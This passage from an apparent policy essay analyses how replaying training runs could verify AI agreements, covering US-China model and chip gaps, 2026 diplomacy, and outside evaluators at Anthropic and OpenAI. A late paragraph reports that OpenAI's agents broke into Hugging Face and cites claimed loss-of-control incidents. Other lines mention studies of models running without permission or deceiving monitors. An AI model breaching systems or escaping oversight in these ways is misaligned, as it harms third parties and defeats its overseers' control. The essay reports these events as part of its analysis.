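The leader loses under both of the simpler rules, and loses most under equal shares, because it has more computing and so must open more segments. A follower could still make a reasonable case for equal shares. If inspectors replay ten segments from each side, they are much more likely to find one of five false segments among the follower's 100 than among the leader's 1,000. Equal shares give both developers about the same chance of being caught for a violation of the same size.

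If leaks depended only on the inspection team, as in the earlier version of the example, the leader would lose 0.5 months under both equal numbers and equal shares.

Equal secrecy costs remove the leader's disadvantage in the example, but changing the number of segments is not enough to make the costs equal. The leader loses 0.6 months by opening a single segment, while the follower has only half a month's worth of secret techniques to lose, however many segments it opens. The last row of the table therefore also assumes better protection for the leader's segment, which halves its chance of leaking. If each developer opened one segment, the leader would need to reduce that chance from 20% to about 3% for the costs to match.

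This kind of equality also gives the follower little assurance. Inspectors would have only a 0.5% chance of finding the leader's five false segments, compared with a 19% chance of finding the follower's. The follower might reasonably refuse terms that protected the leader's secrets by making the leader's cheating harder to detect. A more secure facility would suit both sides better than fewer replays, because it would reduce leaks without reducing the number of segments inspectors can check.

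Neither side can easily prove what its secrets are worth. The leader has an incentive to claim twelve secret techniques when it has six, and the follower can claim a breakthrough it hasn't made. An inspector could check these claims only by examining the secrets. Negotiators may therefore prefer to count segments or measure computing, even if both sides know that the result will be unequal.

The leader and follower could also exchange different kinds of information, as Putin proposed. A follower with few techniques worth copying might open its records of chip purchases in return for access to the leader's training segments. In the previous section's example, the risk of exposing a supply of banned chips counted as a loss of 0.6 months for the follower, the same as the leader's loss from one replayed segment. The exchange would make their total losses nearly equal, but the follower might well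 refuse because it would be giving up the position secret it most wanted to keep.

### Sharing knowledge as payment

A leader could offer the follower benefits in exchange for accepting unequal terms. The nuclear system partly works this way. According to *Governing dual-use technologies* (2024), governments founded the IAEA in 1957 both to promote peaceful uses of nuclear energy and to limit military ones. States without nuclear weapons accept inspections under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which promises them access to civil nuclear technology.

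The leader could share knowledge with the follower instead of submitting to its half of a mutual replay. If inspectors replay one segment from the follower and none from the leader, the follower expects to lose 0.1 months and the leader expects to gain 0.1. If the leader also shares knowledge worth 0.6 months, the follower gains a net 0.5 months, the same as its average gain under mutual replay, and the leader loses a net 0.5. But the leader can choose what to reveal, and it no longer runs a 20% risk of losing all six techniques at once.

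The follower would get a guaranteed benefit instead of an uncertain one, but it could not check the leader's training. This kind of payment therefore best suits an agreement that mainly restrains the follower. If the leader also promised to limit its training, the follower would still need a way to verify that promise.

A leader could also offer a follower something in return for restraint itself, as in the pact that Stafford and Trager model in *The IAEA Solution*. Such a pact can prevent a high-stakes race only if the gap between leader and follower is neither too large nor too small.

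A simplified example, not from the paper, shows why the gap matters. Suppose winning a race is worth 100, each side gives up 20 to race, and the most useful discoveries the leader can share are worth 25 to the follower.

- If the follower has a 10% chance of winning, it expects 10 − 20 = −10 from racing. It will stay out anyway, so the leader has no reason to pay.
- If its chance is 30%, it expects 30 − 20 = 10. Discoveries worth 15 would be enough to persuade it to hold back.
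- If its chance is 50%, it expects 50 − 20 = 30, and nothing that the leader can share would be enough.

The leader must also value the follower's restraint more than the advantage it gives up by sharing discoveries. In the middle case, it expects 70 − 20 = 50 from a race but would get 100 if the follower held back. It could therefore lose up to 50 in advantage by sharing and still do at least as well as in a race.

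Both sides need to be able to confirm that the follower is keeping its promise, so payment does not remove the need for inspection. But payment could make the follower more willing to accept inspections, especially if each payment depended on passing the latest one.

The main objection is that shared knowledge may help the follower build what it has promised not to build. India's 1974 nuclear test used plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. If the shared discoveries in the example raised the follower's chance of winning from 30% to 40%, racing would then be worth 20 to it, and a benefit worth 15 would no longer be enough to persuade it to hold back.

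Even knowledge that didn't help with the banned work would be a poor incentive if the leader shared it all at the start, because the follower could keep it and race anyway. The leader could reduce this risk by sharing a little at a time. It could also offer something it can withdraw, such as access to a finished model through an online service, although the follower might not want to depend on a rival that could cut it off.

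AI may be an especially difficult case because many of its techniques are general. A method that makes training more efficient could help a follower with both medical research and a forbidden training run. Methods for testing models or preventing accidents might be safer to share, but sharing them would persuade the follower only if it valued them more than the chance to catch up.

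## The United States and China in 2026

Proposals for AI agreements between states usually concern the United States and China. The United States is ahead, so if the argument about replay is right, it will want better protection for its secrets or something in return for exposing them. But the Soviet case suggests that China may have as much to hide.

By late November 2026 the two governments had begun talks on AI risks, but news coverage of the talks reports no position from either on inspecting training runs. How they would respond to a replay must therefore be inferred from how far apart they are in AI development, what they have said and what each would want to protect.

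### The gap in models

Epoch AI combines the results of many tests into one score for each model, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In May 2026 it estimated that since January the best open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, had trailed the best closed models by an average of four months, or 8 points. This gap can serve as a proxy for the gap between the countries, because most leading Chinese developers publish the weights of their best models and most leading American developers do not. Some of Epoch AI's scores show that the proxy is imperfect.

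| Model | Country | Weights | Released | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 Pro | United States | Closed | April 2026 | 159.4 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | United States | Closed | November 2025 | 153.5 |
| Kimi K2.6 | China | Open | April 2026 | 151.6 |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | China | Closed | March 2026 | 149.1 |
| gpt-oss-120b | United States | Open | August 2025 | 140.8 |

Kimi K2.6, from the Chinese developer Moonshot, scored higher than Alibaba's closed Qwen 3.6 Plus, so an open model could fairly represent China in April. Kimi K2.6 scored 8 points below GPT-5.5 Pro, which OpenAI released three days later, and 2 points below Gemini 3 Pro, which Google had released five months earlier. The comparison with Gemini 3 Pro puts the national gap at five months or more. However, the scores are imprecise, and Epoch AI's ranges for Kimi K2.6 and GPT-5.5 Pro overlap.

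The substitute would fail if a Chinese developer kept its best model closed, or if an American developer released an open model that matched the best closed ones. It also omits unreleased models, which inspectors might especially want to check.

The gap varies with the skill tested. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts it at six to seven months for hacking and other cyber skills in October 2026. The best open model at the time was GLM-5.3, from the Chinese developer Z.ai. The gap was about seven months on a test of reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly.

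80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* says that the best Chinese models score about as well as American models did six and a half months earlier. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* similarly puts China six to seven months behind, and estimates that the gap would be 13 to 14 months if China could not follow the United States.

ChinaTalk says Chinese developers are "drafting" behind American ones, like cyclists who save energy by riding behind a leader. Chinese developers can train on the outputs of American models (distillation), adopt efficiency gains that American companies have already proved, buy the same specialised training data at a lower price, read about promising techniques, or benefit from espionage.

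If the estimate is right, following saves Chinese developers about seven months. That supports one premise of the replay argument, that the follower can use what it learns. In the earlier example, the leader lost more from a replay if the follower could use more than a sixth of the leaked techniques. Chinese developers seem able to use a much larger share than that, despite having few chips.

### Chips and efficiency

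The gap in computing power is much wider. 80,000 Hours says the United States has roughly 16 times as much AI computing power as China. The Decoder reports an analysis, cited by Anthropic, in which China's Huawei produces 4% as much computing capacity as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. Anthropic campaigns for tighter chip controls, so it has an interest in the figures. Its head of national security policy, Chhabra (2025), told the Senate in written testimony that energy, talent and compute were the resources that mattered most, and that China meaningfully lagged only in compute.

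At the rate of algorithmic progress in the RAND report, which halves the compute needed every eight months, a sixteenfold shortage would put Chinese models 32 months behind. Yet they are only six or seven months behind. The comparison is rough because several companies share a country's computing power, and they also use it to serve customers and run experiments. Still, it suggests that Chinese developers make up for much of the shortage by following American companies, using chips more efficiently, or both.

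Epoch AI's estimates of training compute offer some evidence of efficiency. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, from January 2026, took about 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations to train and scored 148.2. OpenAI's GPT-5, from the previous August, took about 6.6 × 10²⁵ and scored 150.0. Moonshot came close to GPT-5's score with about an eleventh of the compute. Nearly six months of progress at the RAND rate would explain only a 1.6-fold reduction. But Epoch AI labels its figure for GPT-5 speculative, and part of the reduction may have come from copying.

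Alibaba's Qwen3-235B and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, two open models from the summer of 2025, allow a closer comparison. They took almost the same compute to train, and the Chinese model scored 5 points higher. The ranges overlap here too, and OpenAI may have kept its best methods out of a model it was giving away. Efficiency also doesn't prove that a developer has efficiency secrets, since DeepSeek published its best-known methods.

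### What the two governments have agreed

On 20 September 2026 the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the United States had proposed a system for notifying China of AI incidents that could affect national security. He wanted the two leading AI powers to move "from opaque to more transparency" (Sedensky, 2026). That aim could include inspection, but Bessent was talking about warnings after an incident.

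President Trump and President Xi Jinping approved the idea in Washington later that week. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes statements from both governments announcing a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for reporting incidents. The main difference is that the American statement calls AI "super intelligence", the name Trump prefers. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the summit produced no major breakthroughs, though analysts thought the new working groups could help keep disputes from escalating.

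Progress was slow. VOA (2026) reported in mid-November that the incident channel was not yet working and that senior officials were mostly contacting one another directly. In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange ways of testing advanced models before release. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he added that they should have no illusions about their differences. Exchanging test methods would let each side learn how the other looks for dangers, but not check how the other had trained a model.

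Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports that Xi said the two countries should coordinate to guard against the safety risks of AI and keep it under human control. The same day, Trump told other leaders that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, as CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* recounts. A day later, he announced that he and Xi would create "joint guardrails". WGCU's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) notes that he didn't say what the guardrails would be, when the countries would negotiate them or how they would apply.

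Bessent also said the two leaders had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement. VOA found no mention of this in any written statement from the talks. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. A replay would be little help with monitoring, since it can show how a developer trained a model but not how an army uses it.

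Analysts in both countries expect modest results. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University told ABC News (*Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?*, 2026) that both governments want to avoid a catastrophe, but that the value they place on AI in their rivalry makes aggressive joint action very difficult. Poe Zhao, a China technology analyst, told The Indian Express that the most practical places to start are incident reports, uncontrollable AI agents, and misuse by criminals or other non-state groups. Governments could cooperate on all three without opening a training run to inspection.

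Guo Shan of Hutong Research told CNA that the chance of AI safety talks had probably fallen in November, after a scandal over Nvidia chips that had allegedly reached China. She said Chinese officials could see a fight inside the American government and did not know whom to talk to. Wu Xinbo of Fudan University was more hopeful in Global Times. He thought Trump's basic approach to China had survived his party's losses in the midterm elections, and that officials should now put the presidents' understandings into practice.

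Zhao explains that China's rules for public AI services let regulators examine a provider's training data and algorithms. A Chinese developer may therefore already have to show its own government some of what a replay would reveal. Neither the developer nor the government would necessarily show it to Americans, but a replay run by a Chinese regulator would be less novel in China than a foreign inspection. The United States would then have to decide whether to trust the result.

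### Tighter chip controls

While the talks continued, the United States made it harder for Chinese companies to use American chips. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department released a rule aimed at Chinese companies that rent computing power in other countries. The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) describes it as the first American control to cover the remote use of chips as well as their shipment. A supplier now needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if it knows the data centre will give a Chinese company more than a certain amount of computing power.

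The threshold equals about 750 of Nvidia's H100 or H200 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). If each chip performs roughly 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, 750 chips would take more than seven months to train a model with as much compute as Kimi K2.5, and finishing in two months would take about 2,800 chips. Without a licence, a Chinese company could still rent enough chips for experiments or a small model, but it would struggle to train a leading one.

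China's commerce ministry said it was strongly dissatisfied and threatened countermeasures, CNA reports. He Weiwen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Chinese research organisation, told Global Times that the United States needed to take concrete steps to deal with the friction it had introduced.

American policy also lets Chinese companies buy the H200 under licence. Bessent said they had ordered few because China was trying to develop its own chips, in which it was probably "many years behind". He argued in the same interview that American developers had to keep their lead as the best defence against dangerous Chinese models (*Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, The Straits Times).

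### What each side would protect

The following account of what the two countries would hide is inference. No official in either country has described a replay in these terms.

The United States would mainly protect methods and weights. Its developers have techniques that put them about half a year ahead, and Chinese companies have shown that they can turn American know-how into progress. Some of this know-how leaks anyway, which reduces the extra harm from a replay. But followers learn mostly from what a leader has released or discussed. A replay could expose the code behind an unreleased model, giving a follower a head start of several months over anyone who had to wait for the release.

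China's chip supply could be its most sensitive secret, since even a sealed replay might reveal which type of chip a Chinese developer used. The developer may have bought an H200 under licence, but its use of Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips would be harder to explain. Before November, it could have said that it rented them abroad. Under the new rule, that answer could lead American officials to the data centre and give them grounds to stop the data centre's future supplies.

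The rule also covers a data centre's customers if they train models for Chinese companies, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). A training run's records might name such a customer even if the chips raised no suspicion. As the controls tighten, a Chinese developer could lose more by letting American inspectors see where it trained its models.

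If China succeeds in replacing American chips, this risk will shrink. A replay would instead reveal how well Chinese chips perform in a large run and how many a developer needs. That could embarrass China if the chips are poor, or show the United States that its controls are failing.

Distillation gives Chinese developers another reason for secrecy. Tokenfeed reports that in February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of generating more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. According to The Decoder, the alleged method uses thousands of fake accounts to collect the outputs of American models and copy their abilities. Anthropic competes with these companies, so its accusation is not independent proof.

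Inspectors with access to the training data could look for outputs from American models. The results might be ambiguous, because AI-written text is now common on the internet and a developer could collect some by accident. A large, orderly set of answers from one American model would be harder to explain as an accident. Either discovery could help American companies detect and block the accounts involved.

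Chinese developers may have unpublished efficiency methods. If inspection revealed these methods, American companies could apply them to 16 times as much computing power. Chinese companies often publish their models' weights, but the risk remains because weights alone do not reveal the whole training method.

The earlier example can include all these secrets, with all figures still illustrative and losses measured in months of lead. It put the leader's loss from exposed secrets at 0.6 months and the follower's at 0.1, plus 0.6 if a replay might expose a supply of banned chips. Suppose China also has a secret efficiency method that would be worth one month to the United States and has a 20% chance of leaking. Suppose too that a replay has a 10% chance of exposing distillation, and that China would lose two months if it lost access to American outputs. The sealed replay makes every leak one-tenth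 as likely, except that inspectors still learn enough about the chips to threaten the supply.

| Secret | Open replay | Sealed replay |
|---|---|---|
| American training methods | 0.6 | 0.06 |
| Chinese training methods | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| Chinese efficiency method | 0.2 | 0.02 |
| Chinese chip supply | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Chinese use of American outputs | 0.2 | 0.02 |
| **Total for the United States** | **0.6** | **0.06** |
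| **Total for China** | **1.1** | **0.65** |

Under these assumptions, the follower has more to lose from an open replay than the leader. Sealing the facility removes nine-tenths of the American loss but less than half of the Chinese loss. The United States might then think the secrecy problem was solved and not understand why China still refused.

The result depends heavily on which chips the Chinese developer used. If it used only legally bought chips, its loss from an open replay would fall to 0.5 months, slightly below the American figure. A sealed replay that accepted results from any type of chip would also suit China much better, but a cheater could exploit the looser test.

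### Restraint combined with a lasting lead

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on developers to slow down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he argued that AI's abilities were improving too fast for work on preventing its dangers to keep up. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, summarises Amodei's plan in three stages: companies would first admit independent evaluators, then developers in democratic countries would coordinate, and eventually there would be some international coordination that included China.

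Amodei also wants the United States to stay ahead. Zhao points out that the essay combines the slowdown with blocking chip sales to China, restricting unauthorised distillation and preventing the theft of weights. Anthropic had already argued for similar measures in its paper on AI leadership in 2028, saying that stopping distillation and the evasion of export controls might "lock in a 12-24 month lead". It thought a lead of this size would also help efforts to engage Chinese experts on AI safety.

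On 14 September a reporter asked China's Foreign Ministry about the calls to slow down and Amodei's claim that a Chinese lead would threaten American security. The spokesman replied that threat narratives, confrontation and vicious competition would only disrupt the global governance of AI. Zhao reads this as a response to Amodei's framing, which leaves open China's position on any particular way of slowing down. Global Times was harsher. In a passage Alberto quotes, it called the essay an attempt to curb China's AI development and preserve an American monopoly.

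A follower stands to lose more when the two aims are combined. If China is now 6.5 months behind, a lasting lead of 12 to 24 months would put it another 5.5 to 17.5 months behind, far more than the 1.1 months in the table. China might accept a replay that set it back a month if the agreement made both countries safer, but it would have much less reason to accept one that was part of a plan to widen the gap.

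The inspections could also help carry out that plan. To enforce chip controls and stop distillation, American officials need to know where Chinese developers get their computing power and what data they train on. They could learn both from a replay. Even if the inspectors' only official task were to check compliance with a training limit, a Chinese developer could reasonably see them as investigators for the export-control authorities. Zhao expects Beijing to judge such proposals by their competitive consequences as well as their safety benefits.

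The American side replies that the United States will not slow down unless something protects its lead. Trump has resisted a slowdown on the ground that it would help China catch up, and Amodei himself warns that Chinese companies could pull ahead. A small lead worries them because it would not last long in a slowdown. If American progress fell to half its speed while Chinese progress continued unchanged, a lead of six and a half months would disappear in 13 months, while a lead of 24 months would last four years. On this view, chip controls make restraint politically possible, so a China that wants the United States to slow down should prefer restraint with chip controls to no restraint.

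The calculation assumes that China would keep advancing at the same speed, which ChinaTalk disputes. If American companies slowed down or held their models back for longer, Chinese developers would have fewer new American models to learn from, and they would still be short of chips. ChinaTalk concludes that limits on American companies' computing or methods would shrink the American lead but probably not eliminate it, and that longer delays before release might even widen it.

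If so, the United States could slow down with less protection than Amodei proposes, and China need not see a slowdown as part of a campaign to hold it back. But ChinaTalk also uses its estimate to argue that the United States should regulate without waiting for an agreement with China. A leader that did so would need to inspect its rival less and would have less reason to open its own training runs to inspection in return.

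In the American newsletter essay *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) accepts that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but he asks how China would react if the United States gained the overwhelming advantage that Amodei wants. China might reject any inspections that could reveal how dependent it still was on American technology, as the Soviet Union did when it was weak.

An agreement could try to separate inspection from the competition for the lead in AI. It might forbid inspectors to report chip sources or distillation, and forbid both governments to base sanctions or lawsuits on inspection findings. China would have to trust the United States to keep that promise, and the United States would have to ignore evidence of smuggling that its own inspectors had seen. The promise would be easier to believe if this information never reached the inspection facility.

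## Leading and lagging AI companies and outside evaluators

In September 2026, two of the leading AI companies seemed the keenest to accept outside scrutiny. Anthropic committed to admitting embedded evaluators, outside researchers who work inside a company and can see its internal data and systems. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged that his company would do the same. If leaders have the most to lose from scrutiny, we would expect them to be the slowest to accept it.

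### Which companies have accepted scrutiny

Later that month President Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the companies as Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia. Business Standard's *US AI accord* says that each promised technical controls on its models, an internal team to check the controls, an outside auditor or evaluator, and a board committee to oversee the work. The accord is voluntary and does not specify a common auditor or a testing method. A company can largely decide what its auditor sees, so readers can infer little from its signature about how much it values secrecy.

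Governments test models too. In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give the US AI Safety Institute access to major new models before and after release. The institute's successor didn't need such an agreement to test models from China's DeepSeek in 2025, because DeepSeek had published the weights, which lets anyone download and test the models.

Mistral signed the EU's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI, which normally calls for independent outside evaluation of the models that pose the greatest risks. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. Meta did cooperate with METR, an American nonprofit that evaluates advanced models, on a study of whether AI models could start running without permission inside the companies that built them. 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* says OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic also took part.

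The table shows what each developer had accepted by late November 2026. The scores are the Epoch AI figures compared earlier, and a dash means the developer wasn't part of that comparison.

| Developer | Score | Outside scrutiny | Weights | Training methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | – | Embedded METR team; METR study; government tests; accord | Closed | Mostly secret |
| OpenAI | 159.4 (April 2026) | Four embedded assessors announced; METR study; government tests; accord | Best models closed, gpt-oss open | Mostly secret |
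| Google | 153.5 (November 2025) | METR study; accord; EU code | Gemini closed, smaller Gemma models open | Mostly secret |
| Moonshot | 151.6 (April 2026) | No embedded evaluators known | Open | Partly published |
| Alibaba | 149.1 (March 2026) | No embedded evaluators known | Many open, Qwen 3.6 Plus closed | Partly published |
| Meta | – | METR study; accord | Llama models open | Partly published |
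| xAI | – | Accord; safety chapter of EU code | Some older models open | Mostly secret |
| Mistral | – | EU code | Many open | Partly published |
| DeepSeek | – | Peer review of its R1 paper | Open | Published in detail, without the data |

Anthropic and OpenAI have accepted the most scrutiny, and Anthropic belongs near the top even without a score. After Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay on AI policy in June, *Dario's Treebeard Problem*, by the commentator saanyaojha, described the company as the leader.

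A developer's country predicts its behaviour at least as well as its rank does. The American companies face the same public and White House, while Chinese regulators can already examine a provider's training data and algorithms without an embedded evaluator. Mistral, a lagging European developer, has agreed to outside evaluation. There are too few scores to separate the effect of rank from that of nationality.

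### What the evaluators may see and publish

Evaluator access at Anthropic began in October. Anthropic says in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it cannot publish everything relevant to safety, because some of the information could help malicious actors and some, "like compute or training information", is commercially sensitive. Instead, it would show more to evaluators and let them report their conclusions. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes three tiers of access. METR has the highest. Evaluators at the lowest tier make narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish.

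OpenAI announced its programme on 16 November, with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as the assessors. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* show that the terms differ.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team and time | Six people, from October | Six people for four months | Six weeks from early December |
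| Access | Roughly that of Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams | Selected models, checkpoints, training data and monitoring records | A handful of models, selected tests of their behaviour, and safety documents |
| Main limits | No customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture | OpenAI chooses the staff they can speak to and may withhold material | OpenAI approves the team and any further access |
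| Publication | No veto on findings, but Anthropic can require narrow redactions | OpenAI may request redactions, though not just because a finding is unfavourable | OpenAI may request redactions, and Transluce cannot publish results on internal-only models |

METR's work at OpenAI will initially cover misbehaviour in the company's largest reinforcement-learning run. OpenAI acknowledges that this is narrower than METR proposed, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). The magazine's parent company is suing OpenAI, but others make similar criticisms. Transluce says its own access is not comparable to an employee's. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded a safety research group, points out that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal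 Slack messages. OpenAI replies that this kind of assessment has no standards yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors over time.

Unlike the other evaluators, Goodfire produces findings mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. The blogger thezvi compares this arrangement to contract work in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. He also reports that three safety researchers think the new terms make it easy for OpenAI to hide things. OpenAI had recently fired the three, ostensibly for sharing information improperly during an outside collaboration. Whether or not the firings were justified, thezvi expects them to discourage staff from talking to assessors.

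OpenAI and Anthropic are both leaders, so their rank does not explain why Anthropic has offered more. CNA recounts an October Reuters report that both companies had sought significant control over publication because they feared for their trade secrets. Anthropic had since become more flexible, according to someone familiar with the talks.

### What a leader redacts

The clearest evidence of how much secrecy a leading company gives up to outside evaluators comes from a separate METR investigation, which began before the embedded programme. METR spent about 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewing employees to find out whether AI was speeding up the company's research. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* summarises the results. Scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as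 before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI and was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused it.

Anthropic allowed METR to publish these conclusions but removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic describes the redactions as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". In a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, said that the material was commercially sensitive and that publishing it "risks handing out a roadmap for others to go faster". He said this would make AI more dangerous, but accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to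 check.

The two reasons lead to the same redactions, so an outsider can't tell how much each mattered. Either way, a leading developer judged that its rivals could use what it knew, which is an assumption of the argument about replay.

A secret about how to do research faster could also be worth more than the techniques in the earlier example, each of which saves a rival half a month, once, if it leaks. If a leaked research practice let a follower advance 10% faster, it would save the follower 1.2 months in the first year and a total of 2.4 months by the end of the second, unless the follower would have discovered the practice itself by then. With a 20% chance of a leak, the expected losses are 0.24 and 0.48 months. These figures are illustrative, and a replay might not reveal such a practice at all, since it repeats the training and not the research that led to it.

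A lagging developer might also be unable to use the practice. If Anthropic works faster mainly because a strong unreleased model helps its researchers, a rival would need a similar model. That model's weights would then be a more valuable secret than the instructions.

Anthropic was much less protective of its position secrets. METR reported that the company had finished training three unreleased models between July and October. METR also published unflattering conclusions. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), it agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the company's July models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* adds that METR found the company's public risk report had understated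 the acceleration.

This is what one would expect of a leader. News that Anthropic is moving quickly may alarm the public and provoke competitors, but it does not reveal a weakness they could exploit. A developer hiding a chip shortage would have more reason to redact the conclusions themselves.

### Why volunteering does not refute the argument

An evaluator that promises to keep secrets is much less dangerous to a leader than a rival is. In the earlier example, the leader's segment had a 20% chance of leaking, for an expected loss of 0.6 months. If a carefully chosen evaluator had only a 2% chance of leaking the same six techniques, the expected loss would be 0.06 months. A leader that valued the evaluator's work at 0.1 months should invite the evaluator in and still refuse the rival.

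Outside evaluators could still pass one company's secrets to another. METR works with both Anthropic and OpenAI, so it learns the secrets of two close competitors, and any evaluator's staff may later take a job at one of them. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* sets rules on conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods. Companies can manage these risks through contracts and by approving staff, but neither would help much against a foreign government.

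Evaluation also differs from replay in how much the company must disclose. An evaluator can often test whether a model deceives its users, or whether the company's monitoring would detect it, without learning how the company trained the model, whereas a replay requires the training code. Even Anthropic's most generous terms withhold the model's architecture, and nobody could recompute a single training step without it.

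OpenAI's terms come closer to what a replay would require. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes the company as saying assessors may receive "model checkpoints, source code, training and evaluation data", depending on what each assessment needs. Those are most of the inputs to a replay. An assessor with all the inputs for one segment could in principle recompute it on OpenAI's own machines. None of the announced assessments aims to do this, but OpenAI is evidently willing to consider showing such material to outsiders.

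A rival state would also find the verdict unconvincing if the company controlled its evaluator. Readers of METR's report on Anthropic have to trust METR's judgement of material they cannot see. Many may be willing to, but the Chinese government would have little reason to trust an American nonprofit chosen by an American company.

If a leading company opened its training code to a competitor's engineers and asked for little in return, that would be better evidence against the argument, but no company in the table has done so.

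### Other reasons to admit evaluators

Events in the summer of 2026 gave companies a strong reason to repair their reputations. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and other incidents soon came to light. Researchers from METR and another nonprofit investigated, but Mother Jones reports that they spent only six days at OpenAI and had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that were often wrong or overconfident. Altman made his pledge in September. Before OpenAI announced its assessors, California also sued the company, citing 80 incidents that the state said showed a loss of control.

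Reputation explains OpenAI's timing well but Anthropic's less well. In October 2025, long before the attack on Hugging Face, METR (2025) reviewed an Anthropic report on the risk of sabotage by its models. Anthropic shared redacted and unredacted drafts, and METR obtained further non-public evidence in writing and in conversation. McCandlish also says the investigation of Anthropic's research speed began earlier in 2026 and was separate from the September commitment. Still, Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public that autumn, which gave it another reason to look trustworthy.

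Companies may also expect regulation and want to influence it, as the American chemical industry did. The Decoder reports that in June Amodei called for compulsory testing by qualified third parties and for a government agency that could block or withdraw dangerous models. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* says the White House is considering giving the accord legal force. Companies that already work with evaluators will find such a law easier to obey and can argue that it should resemble what they do. Compulsory testing would also burden their competitors, possibly more heavily if those competitors are smaller and have fewer staff to deal with it.

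A more cynical explanation is that leaders want everyone to slow down, and that admitting evaluators makes a slowdown more credible. Suppose a follower is six months behind. If every company halves its pace, the follower will need twelve months to reach the leader's current capability, so the leader keeps the same advantage for twice as long.

Amodei's record counts somewhat against this explanation, since saanyaojha notes that he made the same case when OpenAI was clearly ahead. But a follower can also gain from a slowdown if it expects the leader to slow down more, so his consistency doesn't prove that he is disinterested. Some companies with less of a lead to protect also backed his September call for a slowdown. The Indian Express lists Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI, which signed the accord as xAI, among the supporters, along with OpenAI. Nvidia's Jensen Huang, who sells chips to all of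 them, disagreed.

A company gives up very little by supporting a voluntary slowdown until someone checks whether it has slowed down. For example, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said at the White House that companies had agreed to several layers of auditing, and he stressed the need for public confidence. But the accord did not commit him to showing an auditor how Meta trains its models.

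### What open-weight releases reveal about secrecy

Lagging developers seem to care less about secrecy than leading ones do, judging by their willingness to give their models away. Moonshot and DeepSeek publish the weights of their best models, while Anthropic and OpenAI keep such weights among their most closely guarded assets. DeepSeek has also described its methods in detail and in 2025 released some of its training software.

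A release shows only that the developer expected to gain more than it would lose. For a Chinese developer, the gains can be large. Foreign customers who would not send their data to a Chinese server can run the model on their own servers, and a company short of chips can let others supply the computing power. Publication also attracts users and researchers to a company that few people outside China might otherwise know. Such a company may value secrecy highly and still release a model because it needs the attention more.

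Meta had a different motive. Zuckerberg argued in 2024 that releasing Llama did not undercut Meta's income as it would for a company whose business was selling access to its models. A year later, as Meta spent heavily to catch up with the leaders, he wrote that Meta would have to be careful about what it released.

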